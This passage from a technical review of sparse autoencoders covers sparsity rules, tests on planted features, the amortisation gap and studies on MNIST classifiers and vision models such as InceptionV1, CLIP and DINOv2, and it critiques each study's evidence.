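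BatchTopK relaxes this limit. For a batch of B inputs, it keeps the B × K largest readings in the whole batch, so some inputs get more than K latents and others fewer. Outside training, the method uses a fixed threshold estimated from the training data, so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The comparison with JumpReLU, another design, gave mixed results for how well Gemma still predicted text.

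*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a drawback of pooling the budget across a batch, an "activation lottery" in which rare but strong features take up most of it. The paper tests for this with artificial data in which some features appear on 2 per cent of inputs with a typical strength of 1, and others on 20 per cent with a typical strength of 0.2.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and readings below it become zero. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a bias of −0.31 removed the false readings of a feature's neighbours but also reduced the true reading from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 would remove the false readings of 0.31 and leave the true reading at 1.

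The thresholds are hard to train. JumpReLU SAEs usually penalize the number of active latents instead of the sum of activations. That number changes in jumps, so training has no slope to follow. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the method needs artificial slopes, and that someone has to tune the width over which they apply.

The table compares these rules on made-up readings of four latents for two inputs. The first row shows shrinkage by 0.1. BatchTopK treats the two inputs as one batch, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 0.35, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.05.

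| Rule | Input with readings 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Input with readings 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 |

If the last two readings of the stronger input were 0.5 and 0.45, BatchTopK would give all four places to that input, and the weaker one would have no active latents.

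A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is trained so that nested groups of its latents can each reconstruct the input vector. With 512 latents, training might minimise the sum of the reconstruction errors from the first 32, the first 128, and all 512. The first 32 must therefore cover broad properties, which leaves the finer ones to the rest. This is meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption, in which narrow latents in a large dictionary displace general ones. A Matryoshka SAE still needs one of the other rules to make the code sparse.

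### An older use of TopK on digits

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013, before it was used in interpretability. They called their models k-sparse autoencoders and tested them on MNIST. These autoencoders reconstructed the 784 brightness values of each image rather than the activations of another network.

An autoencoder trained on images is easy to confuse with one trained on a classifier's hidden activations, because the training procedure is nearly the same. If a latent in an autoencoder trained on images responds to horizontal strokes at the top, this shows that such strokes are a useful building block for pictures of digits. That would be true even if no classifier had ever been trained. To learn whether the classifier represents top strokes, we have to train the autoencoder on the classifier's 64 hidden activations instead of the pixels. Even then, a latent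 might reflect a regularity of the images that is present in the hidden layer but doesn't affect the classifier's answers.

### Recovering planted features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the right directions, so to check the directions, researchers need data whose features they chose themselves. In an early experiment from 2022, a team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They built each artificial activation vector from about five of these directions, with strengths between 0 and 1, and used some directions more often than others. They trained an ordinary autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 512 latents on these vectors.

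The team measured success by mean max cosine similarity, which is the highest cosine similarity between each planted direction and any learned direction, averaged over all planted directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while a random dictionary of this size would score about 0.2. The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of penalties. When the penalty was too weak, it still reconstructed the vectors well but did not find the directions. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the planted set also worked if the penalty rose with dictionary size, though the score fell slowly as they grew. If the dictionary or the penalty was too large, some latents were dead, meaning they almost never became active.

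When the team applied the same procedure to a language model with 31 million parameters, agreement between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, and they couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features.

The similarity measure ignores extra directions in the dictionary. In the two-neuron example, if the true features are A and B and the dictionary contains A, B and C, the score is still a perfect 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, adds two measures. One pairs each true direction with a different latent, so that a single latent can't count as the match for several features. The other, feature uniqueness, is the number of different true features the latents track, divided by the number of latents. For the dictionary of A, B and C, the paired score is still 1, but uniqueness falls to two thirds because the best match for C is a feature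 that another latent already tracks.

### What a single pass through the encoder misses

The right dictionary is only half of the solution, because the encoder must also find the right strengths. O'Neill and Klindt prove that an SAE's encoder cannot always do this, even where a better method could. They consider N features, of which at most K are active at once (with K at least 2), stored in M dimensions, where

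K log(N/K) ≤ M < N.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that the features' strengths can then be recovered, up to their signs, if storing the features roughly preserves the distances between different combinations of them. A search over possible codes can find these strengths, but an encoder that applies one weighted sum and one fixed function per latent cannot recover them all. O'Neill and Klindt call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

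Their proof begins with N inputs, each with a different single feature active. A table of the true feature strengths, with one row per input, has N independent rows. The encoder receives these inputs in only M dimensions, where M is smaller than N, so a table of its weighted sums has at most M independent rows. The weighted sums therefore can't equal the true strengths, and recovering the strengths depends on the function applied afterwards. In the pentagon, for example, a bias and a ReLU recovered each of five features from two numbers when only one feature was active and its strength stayed within limits.

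Suppose the strengths of directions A, B and C vary freely, only one direction is active at a time, and a latent should respond to C but not to A or B. Its encoder weight on the first neuron can't be positive, because a strong enough A would then overcome any negative bias and activate the latent. For the same reason, its weight on the second neuron can't be positive. Its bias can't be positive either, or a very weak A would activate it. With no positive weights or bias, the latent never responds to C. A search over codes avoids this problem because it can compare the loss from using A, B or C for each vector.

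O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active on each input. They compared the usual encoder with a multilayer perceptron, full sparse coding, and a search over codes that used the SAE's own dictionary. They scored each method by pairing each true feature with one latent and averaging the correlations. When they supplied the true dictionary, the perceptron scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the usual encoder, and the search scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10 per cent on the features' strengths. Sparse coding and the perceptron both beat the SAE by about 10 per cent on the features' directions, which suggests that training with a weak encoder also produces a worse dictionary. The features were uncorrelated and the SAEs were basic L1 models, so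 the gap may differ for TopK or JumpReLU.

One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a more powerful one might compute combinations that the original network never uses. O'Neill and Klindt consider this worry overcautious and tested a perceptron encoder on GPT-2 Small, using 16,896 latents for activation vectors of 768 numbers. At almost the same L0, about 40, its normalised error was 0.051, compared with 0.062 for the usual encoder. GPT-4's descriptions of 200 latents from each encoder predicted their activations about equally well. But this comparison doesn't answer the objection, because a latent can be easy to describe without being used in the model's computation. Most latents in both dictionaries were also dead, 66 per cent with the perceptron and 71 per cent with the usual encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, that a better approximation to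 the best sparse code is not evidence that the code contains the intended features.

### When to expect recovery

The condition in the theorem gives a rough estimate of how many features can be active at once in a layer. If we use natural logarithms and ignore an unknown constant factor, the 2022 experiment needed about 23 dimensions for five active features out of 512, and it had 256. A digit classifier's 64 neurons could also be enough for that. With 20 features active at once, the requirement would rise to about 65 dimensions, which is roughly the classifier's limit.

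*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment close to this limit, with 3,200 features planted in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active. The same formula gives about 101 dimensions for this case. The dictionaries had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the vectors fairly well, explaining 67 to 73 per cent of their variance, but recovered almost none of the planted features. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common, so the information was present in the data, and crowding alone can't explain why the other designs failed.

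When the experiment gave the features different frequencies, all the designs found only the most common ones, with TopK again doing best. Rare features are also a concern in a digit classifier, because a property found in one image in a thousand appears only 60 times in the training set. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work on language models that makes rare concepts easier to find by choosing training data in which they are more common and giving them more weight in the loss. This approach requires some idea of which concepts to look for.

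The features must also be sparse enough. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs theoretically and test them on 20 planted features. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. In slides on the same work, they name two forms of failure, feature shrinking and feature vanishing. The theory assumes an idealised autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share their weights, so its exact limits may not apply to other designs. It is consistent with the pentagon example, where decoding failed once several features were active together.

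Even with suitable features, the result depends on settings that nobody can determine from a real network. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test from the 2026 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with 128 planted features and a varying number active per input. A feature counted as recovered if a latent matched it with a similarity of at least 0.9. TopK recovered 126 features (98.4 per cent) at K = 20, but only 30 (23.4 per cent) at K = 50. A larger K usually gives a better reconstruction, so anyone who chose K by reconstruction error alone would tend to choose the worse dictionary.

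Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on frequency. In their experiments, a latent reliably learned a feature when it was active about as often as the feature occurred in the data. Raising K from 20 to 50 makes the average latent active two and a half times as often, which could make many latents active more often than their features occur. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and adjusts the biases so that each group is active at a chosen frequency. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature if the activation vectors are sums of a few features with non-negative strengths and several other conditions hold.

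The success of Group Bias Adaptation still depends on choosing frequencies that cover those of the features. In the test with 128 features, it recovered all of them when its groups covered the right range, and five (3.9 per cent) when they didn't.

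## What have sparse autoencoders found in MNIST networks?

Few people have published results from sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden activations of an MNIST classifier. The main attempts are two small student projects and one research paper that compares many networks. Other studies use MNIST but train the autoencoder directly on the images. Because the classifier's true features are unknown, all of these studies rely on indirect measures.

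### From 64 neurons to 256 latents

*Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, a 2023 project from an MIT deep learning course, began with a four-layer classifier that was 97.8 per cent accurate. The student trained an autoencoder with 256 latents on a layer of 64 neurons. The version that worked better used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, so each latent had the same direction for encoding and decoding.

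The aim was to rewrite the classifier itself, by replacing the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers with connections between latents. The classifier computes its second layer from its first as x₂ = ReLU(Wx₁ + b). If D₁ is the decoder for the first layer, and E₂ and e₂ are the encoder weights and biases for the second, the second layer's latents depend on the first layer's as follows:

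z₂ = ReLU(E₂ ReLU(WD₁z₁ + b) + e₂)

This formula has one ReLU inside another. The student approximated it with a single layer, z₂ ≈ ReLU(W₂z₁ + b₂), and trained W₂ and b₂ with a loss that combined squared error and an L1 sparsity term. Ignoring the inner ReLU gives W₂ = E₂WD₁ and b₂ = E₂b + e₂ as possible starting values, but training reached a much lower loss from random ones.

| Measure | Neurons | Latents |
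|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 64 | 256 |
| Units above 0.3 in size on one random input | 38 | 7 |
| Connecting weights above 0.1 in size | 2,205 | 458 |
| Classifier accuracy | 97.8% | 94% |

We should expect some drop from the number of active neurons (38) to the number of active latents (seven), because the L1 penalty favors small latent activations whatever the layer represents. The counts also depend on the threshold. Suppose only one latent is active, and its direction has length 1 and gives each of the 64 neurons a weight of 0.125. If the latent has strength 2, every neuron has the value 0.25, so the latent exceeds a threshold of 0.3 but none of the neurons do. At strength 3, every neuron has the value 0.375, so the latent and all 64 neurons exceed the threshold.

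A threshold also excludes weak activity. The other 249 latents could all have been active below 0.3, and L0 would have counted them. Checking whether seven is typical would take an average over the test set rather than a single random image.

The connecting weights raise similar problems. If the second layer also had 64 neurons and 256 latents, the share of weights above 0.1 fell from 54 per cent of 4,096 neuron connections to 0.7 per cent of 65,536 latent connections. But the loss for the latent connections included a sparsity term, and the student mentions no such term for the classifier. The student concluded that a fraction of the parameters gave comparable performance, but doesn't describe removing the small weights before measuring accuracy, so we can't attribute the 94 per cent accuracy to the 458 large weights alone. The error rate also nearly tripled, from 2.2 to 6 per cent. And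 because the latent connections started from random values, they show that a simple rule can roughly predict one layer's latents from another's, which may not be how the classifier computes them.

The student then tried several ways of visualising the latents but did not find them much more interpretable than the neurons. The project moved on to a small language model in the hope of clearer results. *MNIST-SAE Log 3*, a learner's diary about a similar attempt, describes the same problem. The learner could not work out how to tell which feature of the classifier a latent represented.

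These are personal impressions, not backed by a score or a blind comparison. The neurons may already have been about as clear as anything in the layer, or the autoencoder may have been poor. Its squared error was 0.040. If that is an average per neuron, the typical error was 0.2, which is large compared with a threshold of 0.3.

### Drawing digits from latents

Tsujimura (2025), in *Welcome to my AI safety project*, tried to interpret latents by turning them back into images. The project, from an AI safety course, used a classifier with 49 hidden neurons and an autoencoder with 98 latents. Tsujimura reported that only two to five latents strongly influenced the reconstruction for each digit, and that activating a digit's important latents produced images resembling that digit.

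The code for this part is in the project's notebook *Experiment 3*. For all images of a given digit, it sets each latent to zero in turn and records how much the autoencoder's loss rises. It then keeps the 30 latents with the largest effect, not just two to five, and sets the other 68 to zero. It decodes the result into 49 neuron values, averages them over the whole training set, and passes the average to a separate one-layer network that Tsujimura trained to draw images from hidden activations. The training set includes images of every digit and scrambled images that Tsujimura added as an eleventh class, so the pictures for two digits differ only because they use different sets of 30 latents.

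Tsujimura judged that the pictures of 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 came out well, but those of 4 and 8 did not. The 4s may have come out poorly because the printed lists of latents for 4 and 9 overlap so much. They share 21 of their 30 latents, while two random lists would share about nine, and the same latent comes first in both. Another latent comes first for 0, 3 and 5, so it can't be a detector for just one of those digits.

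The notebook has no pictures made from 30 random latents or from the most influential neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoder contributed. The drawing network had already learned to turn the 49 neuron values into digits without any latents. Tsujimura also did not report feeding the altered activations to the classifier's output layer, which would have shown whether the classifier assigned them to the intended digit.

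There is a further problem with the sparsity setting. The penalty compares each latent's average activation m with a target r:

r ln(r/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))

This penalty is zero when m equals r, so a low target keeps average activations low. Tsujimura treated r = 0.999 as the setting for high sparsity, but it favours higher activations, since a latent averaging 0.1 has a penalty of 2.29 and one averaging 0.5 has a penalty of only 0.69. The final loss of 0.0061 supports this reading. It includes 0.0001 times the sum of the penalties for all 98 latents, so the average penalty was at most 0.62, which implies average activations typically above 0.5. The classifier's own hidden activations only range from 0 to 1, so these latents were probably active fairly often.

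Tsujimura's observations in the notebook are consistent with this. Activity was concentrated in a few latents at r = 0.1 and spread widely at r = 0.999, yet the claim about two to five influential latents comes from the r = 0.999 setting.

### A claim of superposition

Tsujimura also concluded that the classifier showed superposition, based on a second network trained to compress the classifier's 49 hidden activations into two units and reconstruct them, much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Without a sparsity penalty, the 49 neurons lined up along two main directions in the space of the two units. In *Experiment 2*, Tsujimura applied the penalty described above, with r = 0.999, to the two units and the classifier's hidden layer, and the neurons spread out in more than two directions.

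These directions belong to the second network. With 49 inputs and only two units, it must either overlap the inputs or drop most of them, whatever the classifier does. Tsujimura also counts each neuron as one feature, and 49 features in 49 dimensions could all be at right angles. Sparsity was a property of the data for Elhage and colleagues, but in Tsujimura's experiment it was a term in the training loss. That term changed both networks, and at r = 0.999 it probably made activations higher rather than rarer. The experiment shows that a two-unit bottleneck can arrange activations from a digit network in more than two directions, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's 49 neurons represent more than 49 features.

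### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues developed a measure of superposition that can be applied to the classifier's own hidden layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer, add up each latent's activations over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

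F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is small when a few latents account for most of the activation, and reaches its maximum, D, when all D latents have equal shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons, N, gives ψ. Bereska and colleagues interpret ψ above 1 as superposition.

The examples below are invented, for a layer of two neurons and a dictionary of four latents.

| Shares of the four latents | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|
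| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values for superposition from the models' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on the models' activations and used the autoencoders to estimate superposition. The estimates correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by superposition, but weaker evidence that its absolute values are accurate, because doubling every estimate would not change the correlation.

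The absolute numbers matter because ψ = 1 is the threshold for superposition. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and the dictionary has three latents, one for each feature and one for their combination. If the three latents have equal shares, F is 3 and ψ is 1.5, although the layer has only two features and no superposition.

The size of the dictionary also affects the count. Bereska and colleagues tested dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of neurons. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and solved parity puzzles, which involve determining whether four selected bits contain an odd number of ones. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising at every size they tried, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several latents. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.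 They therefore advise using F to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings, and warn against treating it as a literal count of features.

### Narrow and wide MNIST networks

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test whether overlapping features make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. If so, training a network to resist such changes should reduce superposition.

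The MNIST experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 8, 32, 128 or 512 neurons, as well as deeper and convolutional networks, on tasks with two to ten classes. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each image in 40 small steps to increase the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. The largest allowed change to any pixel was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The autoencoders had four latents per neuron and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

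The effect depended on the network's width and the number of classes. As the allowed changes increased, networks with 8 or 32 hidden neurons lost effective features, while those with 128 or 512 gained them. Across architectures, feature counts on two-class tasks rose to as much as twice their starting level, while on ten-class tasks they fell by up to 60 per cent, especially in early layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images with the same size and number of classes, the results shifted further towards losing features.

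Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist the changes, while a network without it has to drop some. This would explain the pattern, but they did not identify which features appeared or disappeared. The statistical evidence was also weaker for fully connected networks (p of about 0.09) than for convolutional ones (p below 0.02), and they do not know why. Against the general trend, some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class networks.

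These results don't show whether an MNIST network has superposition. The paper and its appendices report the MNIST counts only as ratios to the counts for the same network without adversarial training. A doubling could mean that ψ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 1 to 2, and only the second case would involve superposition. The sparse autoencoder had four latents per neuron, so ψ could not exceed 4, however many features a layer represented.

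### How the autoencoder's design shapes the result

Studies of autoencoders trained directly on MNIST images show how much the dictionary depends on the method, though not what a classifier represents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained five types on the same images. With 1,000 latents and a sparsity level of ten, the ReLU autoencoder's most frequently active directions resembled whole digits, while those of the JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders resembled pen strokes.

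The fifth type used matching pursuit, which picks the latent whose direction best matches the image, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. This makes it easier to use directions that overlap, since each choice takes account of the earlier ones. When the latents were ranked by how often they were used, the top ones were strokes. When they were ranked by average activation, the top ones were clean, idealised digits. The autoencoder tended to choose the digit-like latents first and then refine them with strokes.

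The same caution applies to a classifier's hidden layer. If a ReLU autoencoder finds latents for whole digits there, the classifier may represent each digit as a single feature, or the result may reflect the autoencoder's design, and a different autoencoder might have found strokes in the same activations.

The random starting weights also affect which latents an autoencoder learns. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes autoencoders with 1,568 latents, trained on MNIST images from three random starts. With decoder directions of length 1 and matching starting weights in the encoder and decoder, only 1.9 per cent of the live latents met a strict test for recurring across the three runs. Adding a penalty on the squares of the weights raised this to 22.5 per cent. The recurring latents also looked easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones.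 Most live latents still did not recur, so a striking latent from a single run may be an accident of its starting weights. Hidden activations may give more or less stable results than pixels, but neither of the two student projects reports checking this.

### Why MNIST may show little superposition

Superposition is useful to a network when it has more helpful features than dimensions and those features are rarely active. A typical MNIST classifier may not meet these conditions. It benefits only from features that help it tell ten digits apart, and a layer of 64 neurons may have room for all of them.

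Many properties of handwritten digits are also common. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) reports that some latent dimensions in a sparse model of MNIST images stayed active for all ten digits. These dimensions corresponded to stroke thickness, slant and vertical scaling. If a classifier has a feature for such a property, that feature interferes with any overlapping feature on nearly every image, so it is a poor candidate for sharing a dimension.

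When features are active only some of the time, the benefit of storing two in one dimension depends on how common they are. Storing them as an opposed pair, instead of giving the dimension to just one of them, multiplies the expected error by 2p, where p is the probability that each is active. This cuts the error by 98 per cent for features found in 1 per cent of images, but by only 20 per cent for strokes found in 40 per cent of images.

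A network trained on MNIST is also unlikely to learn many very rare features, which would gain most from sharing. A property found in one image in 10,000 would appear only about six times in the training set, so representing it would do little to improve the classifier.

Bereska and colleagues found that superposition seemed to be absent in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that reversed or sorted short sequences of numbers. They measured about 12 effective features for reversal and ten for sorting. When they compressed the networks into fewer dimensions, ψ rose towards 1 and then stopped. When compressed further, the networks failed instead of packing in more features. They suggest this is probably because the tasks need much the same features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. Digits are more varied, but the features that all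 digits share would also interfere constantly if they overlapped.

The argument is weaker for very narrow layers. In a layer of eight neurons, the ten digit classes alone would outnumber the dimensions. Class features are also well suited to sharing neurons, because an image normally shows only one digit and two of these features should rarely be active together. The eight-neuron networks of Bereska and colleagues are therefore more likely to show superposition than a 64-neuron classifier, and a project could vary the width to look for where superposition begins.

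## What have sparse autoencoders found in larger image networks?

A network that classifies photographs is a better candidate for superposition than a digit classifier. ImageNet, the usual training set, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so many useful features appear in only a small fraction of the images. Researchers have also spent years studying single neurons in some of these networks, so they can compare an autoencoder's latents with neurons they already understand well.

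### From photographs to activation vectors

The hidden layer of a simple digit classifier gives one activation vector per image. A convolutional layer gives one vector for each position on a grid, because it applies the same set of filters, called channels, at every position. The autoencoder treats each position as a separate sample and the channels as the neurons. It uses one dictionary for all positions, so a latent for curves can activate wherever a curve appears, and its activations across the grid form a map of the image.

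A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector for each one, called a token. Each layer updates the tokens using information from the other patches. An autoencoder trained on these tokens treats each patch as a sample. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. An autoencoder trained on class tokens gives one code per image but no map of where each feature is active.

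Both kinds of network supply plenty of data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, obtained 49 vectors per image from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and 196 from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Over the whole of ImageNet, ConvNeXt yields more than 60 million vectors and DINOv2 more than 250 million. But taking more patches from each photograph does not increase the number of photographs that contain a rare property.

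### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Its curve detectors are probably its best-understood neurons, and each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. Earlier researchers catalogued these neurons, but no neuron in their set preferred certain orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions for several of the missing orientations.

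Gorton trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on five early layers, using ten positions from each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activation size. The expansion factor rose from 2 in the first layer to 8 in the last two, and training used about 5 billion activation vectors. The curve detectors are in the fifth layer, mixed3b, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel. Gorton used only the 5-by-5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

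For the main test, taken from the earlier neuron studies, Gorton showed InceptionV1 artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each neuron and latent responded, in standard deviations of its activation. Plotting the responses against orientation shows which curves each unit responds to most strongly. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between those neurons' orientations.

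Responses to artificial curves are stronger evidence than a row of top images because the curves differ only in orientation and radius, so the background or texture of a photograph can't explain the preference. The test also existed before anyone had trained an autoencoder on this network. For real photographs, Gorton sampled examples from ten equal intervals between zero and the latent's maximum activation, so that a description had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones.

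Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. Of the three latents with the largest weights on this neuron, two each responded to one of the orientations and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was an error by the autoencoder, so he trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve latent's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve latents rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the choice of penalty again affects what the dictionary contains.

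The number of curve features is similarly uncertain. Suppose one neuron responds most to curves at 0 degrees, another responds most to curves at 40 degrees, and both respond to a wide range of orientations. Their sum is then largest near 20 degrees, so a latent that adds them would respond most to curves between the two, and a larger dictionary could add latents for 10 and 30 degrees. The layer encodes these orientations in the joint activity of several neurons, and cataloguing neurons one at a time misses this. But orientation varies continuously, so the results don't show that the network has a separate feature for each new latent. Gorton also did not report whether removing the new directions changes InceptionV1's classifications.

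Restricting the autoencoder to one group of filters also mattered. When Gorton later trained on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated latents had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight on the 5-by-5 filters. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the restriction probably affected them less than other features. Gorton called the work a very early report and presented examples without trying to show how typical they were. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also gives examples of superposition across layers.

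### Scoring every latent

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared whole layers of neurons with whole dictionaries. They studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Their monosemanticity score is an average of the similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the unit:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

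The sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The activations a are rescaled between 0 and 1, and s is the cosine similarity between the vectors that another network, DINOv2, produces for the two images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which could not produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports.

The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 with a dictionary no larger than the layer, and 1.00 at an expansion factor of 64. Comparing only the best units favours large dictionaries, which have more chances of a high score. Across the whole last layer, about 90 per cent of latents in the smallest dictionary still scored higher than the original neurons. Overall scores rose up to an expansion factor of 4 and then fell, ending below those of the smallest dictionary.

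To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of 16 top images looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score on 79 per cent of 1,000 questions. However, people saw only the top images, while the score uses every image. For example, ten images in a set of 1,000 might show parrots, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two parrots and zero for every other pair. A latent with activation 1 on the parrots and 0 elsewhere would score 0.9. A neuron with activation 1 on the parrots and an average of 0.5 elsewhere would have the same top ten but score about 0.0003. Latents therefore score higher than neurons partly because the autoencoder's training forces them to be zero on most images.

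Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained autoencoders on patches from three image networks and reported monosemanticity scores from 0.0004 to 0.106. For every network and dataset, the autoencoder with the most active latents scored highest and the one with the fewest scored lowest, whereas Pach and colleagues had found that sparser codes scored higher. Dividing by the number of pairs would tend to produce this reversal, because a latent active on few images would score low however similar those images were, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

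Chiaburu and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent from captions of image patches, then predict the latent's activations from the description. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. These averages did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Some of the low values may be due to poor captions, since a caption leaves out much of what a patch contains.

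### Changing a latent and watching the output

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested their interpretations by changing latents. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents, an expansion factor of 32, on patches from CLIP and DINOv2. To change latent i from zᵢ to zᵢ′, they reconstructed the activation vector with the new value and added back the original reconstruction error. The result is

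x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the latent's direction. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place, so a change in the output must come from moving along dᵢ.

When Stevens and colleagues reduced a latent for blue feathers, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a DINOv2 latent for sand in every patch of a beach photograph. A classifier that labels each patch then labelled the sandy areas as earth or water, and its labels for the rest of the scene barely changed. These examples show that the outputs depend on the chosen directions, but they were mostly picked by hand, so they provide little evidence of how often a latent's description predicts the effect of changing it.

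Pach and colleagues ran a broader test on LLaVA, a system that passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. They asked it to describe an image in one word, before and after setting a latent to 100 in every patch, and measured how similar the word was to the latent's top images. For a blank white image, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259 across 1,000 latents changed one at a time. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the difference between those two scores. This shows that the language model responds to these directions as expected, but not that CLIP itself relies on them. A value of 100 may also be far outside the normal range.

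### Different dictionaries from the same activations

As with the MNIST autoencoders, the random starting weights affect the dictionary. Fel and colleagues measured this effect by pairing the directions from two runs one to one, choosing the pairs to maximize their average cosine similarity. The average was only 0.54 for TopK dictionaries with 2,000 latents on DINOv2. They loosely interpreted this to mean that half the directions recur in another run, but the average would also be near 0.5 if every direction had only a partial match.

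They designed the archetypal SAE to fix this instability. It requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, where ordinary training lets a direction point anywhere. Using every vector would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first grouped the vectors into 32,000 clusters and took the centre cⱼ of each. Direction i is then

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ,

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the centres fixed. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, which improves the reconstruction.

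| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal method nearly removes the instability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the directions are right. In the published pseudocode, every direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. This could explain some of the agreement. The restriction can also exclude correct directions. If two features always occur together in varying amounts, every weighted average of the activation vectors contains both, and only the small correction could begin to separate them.

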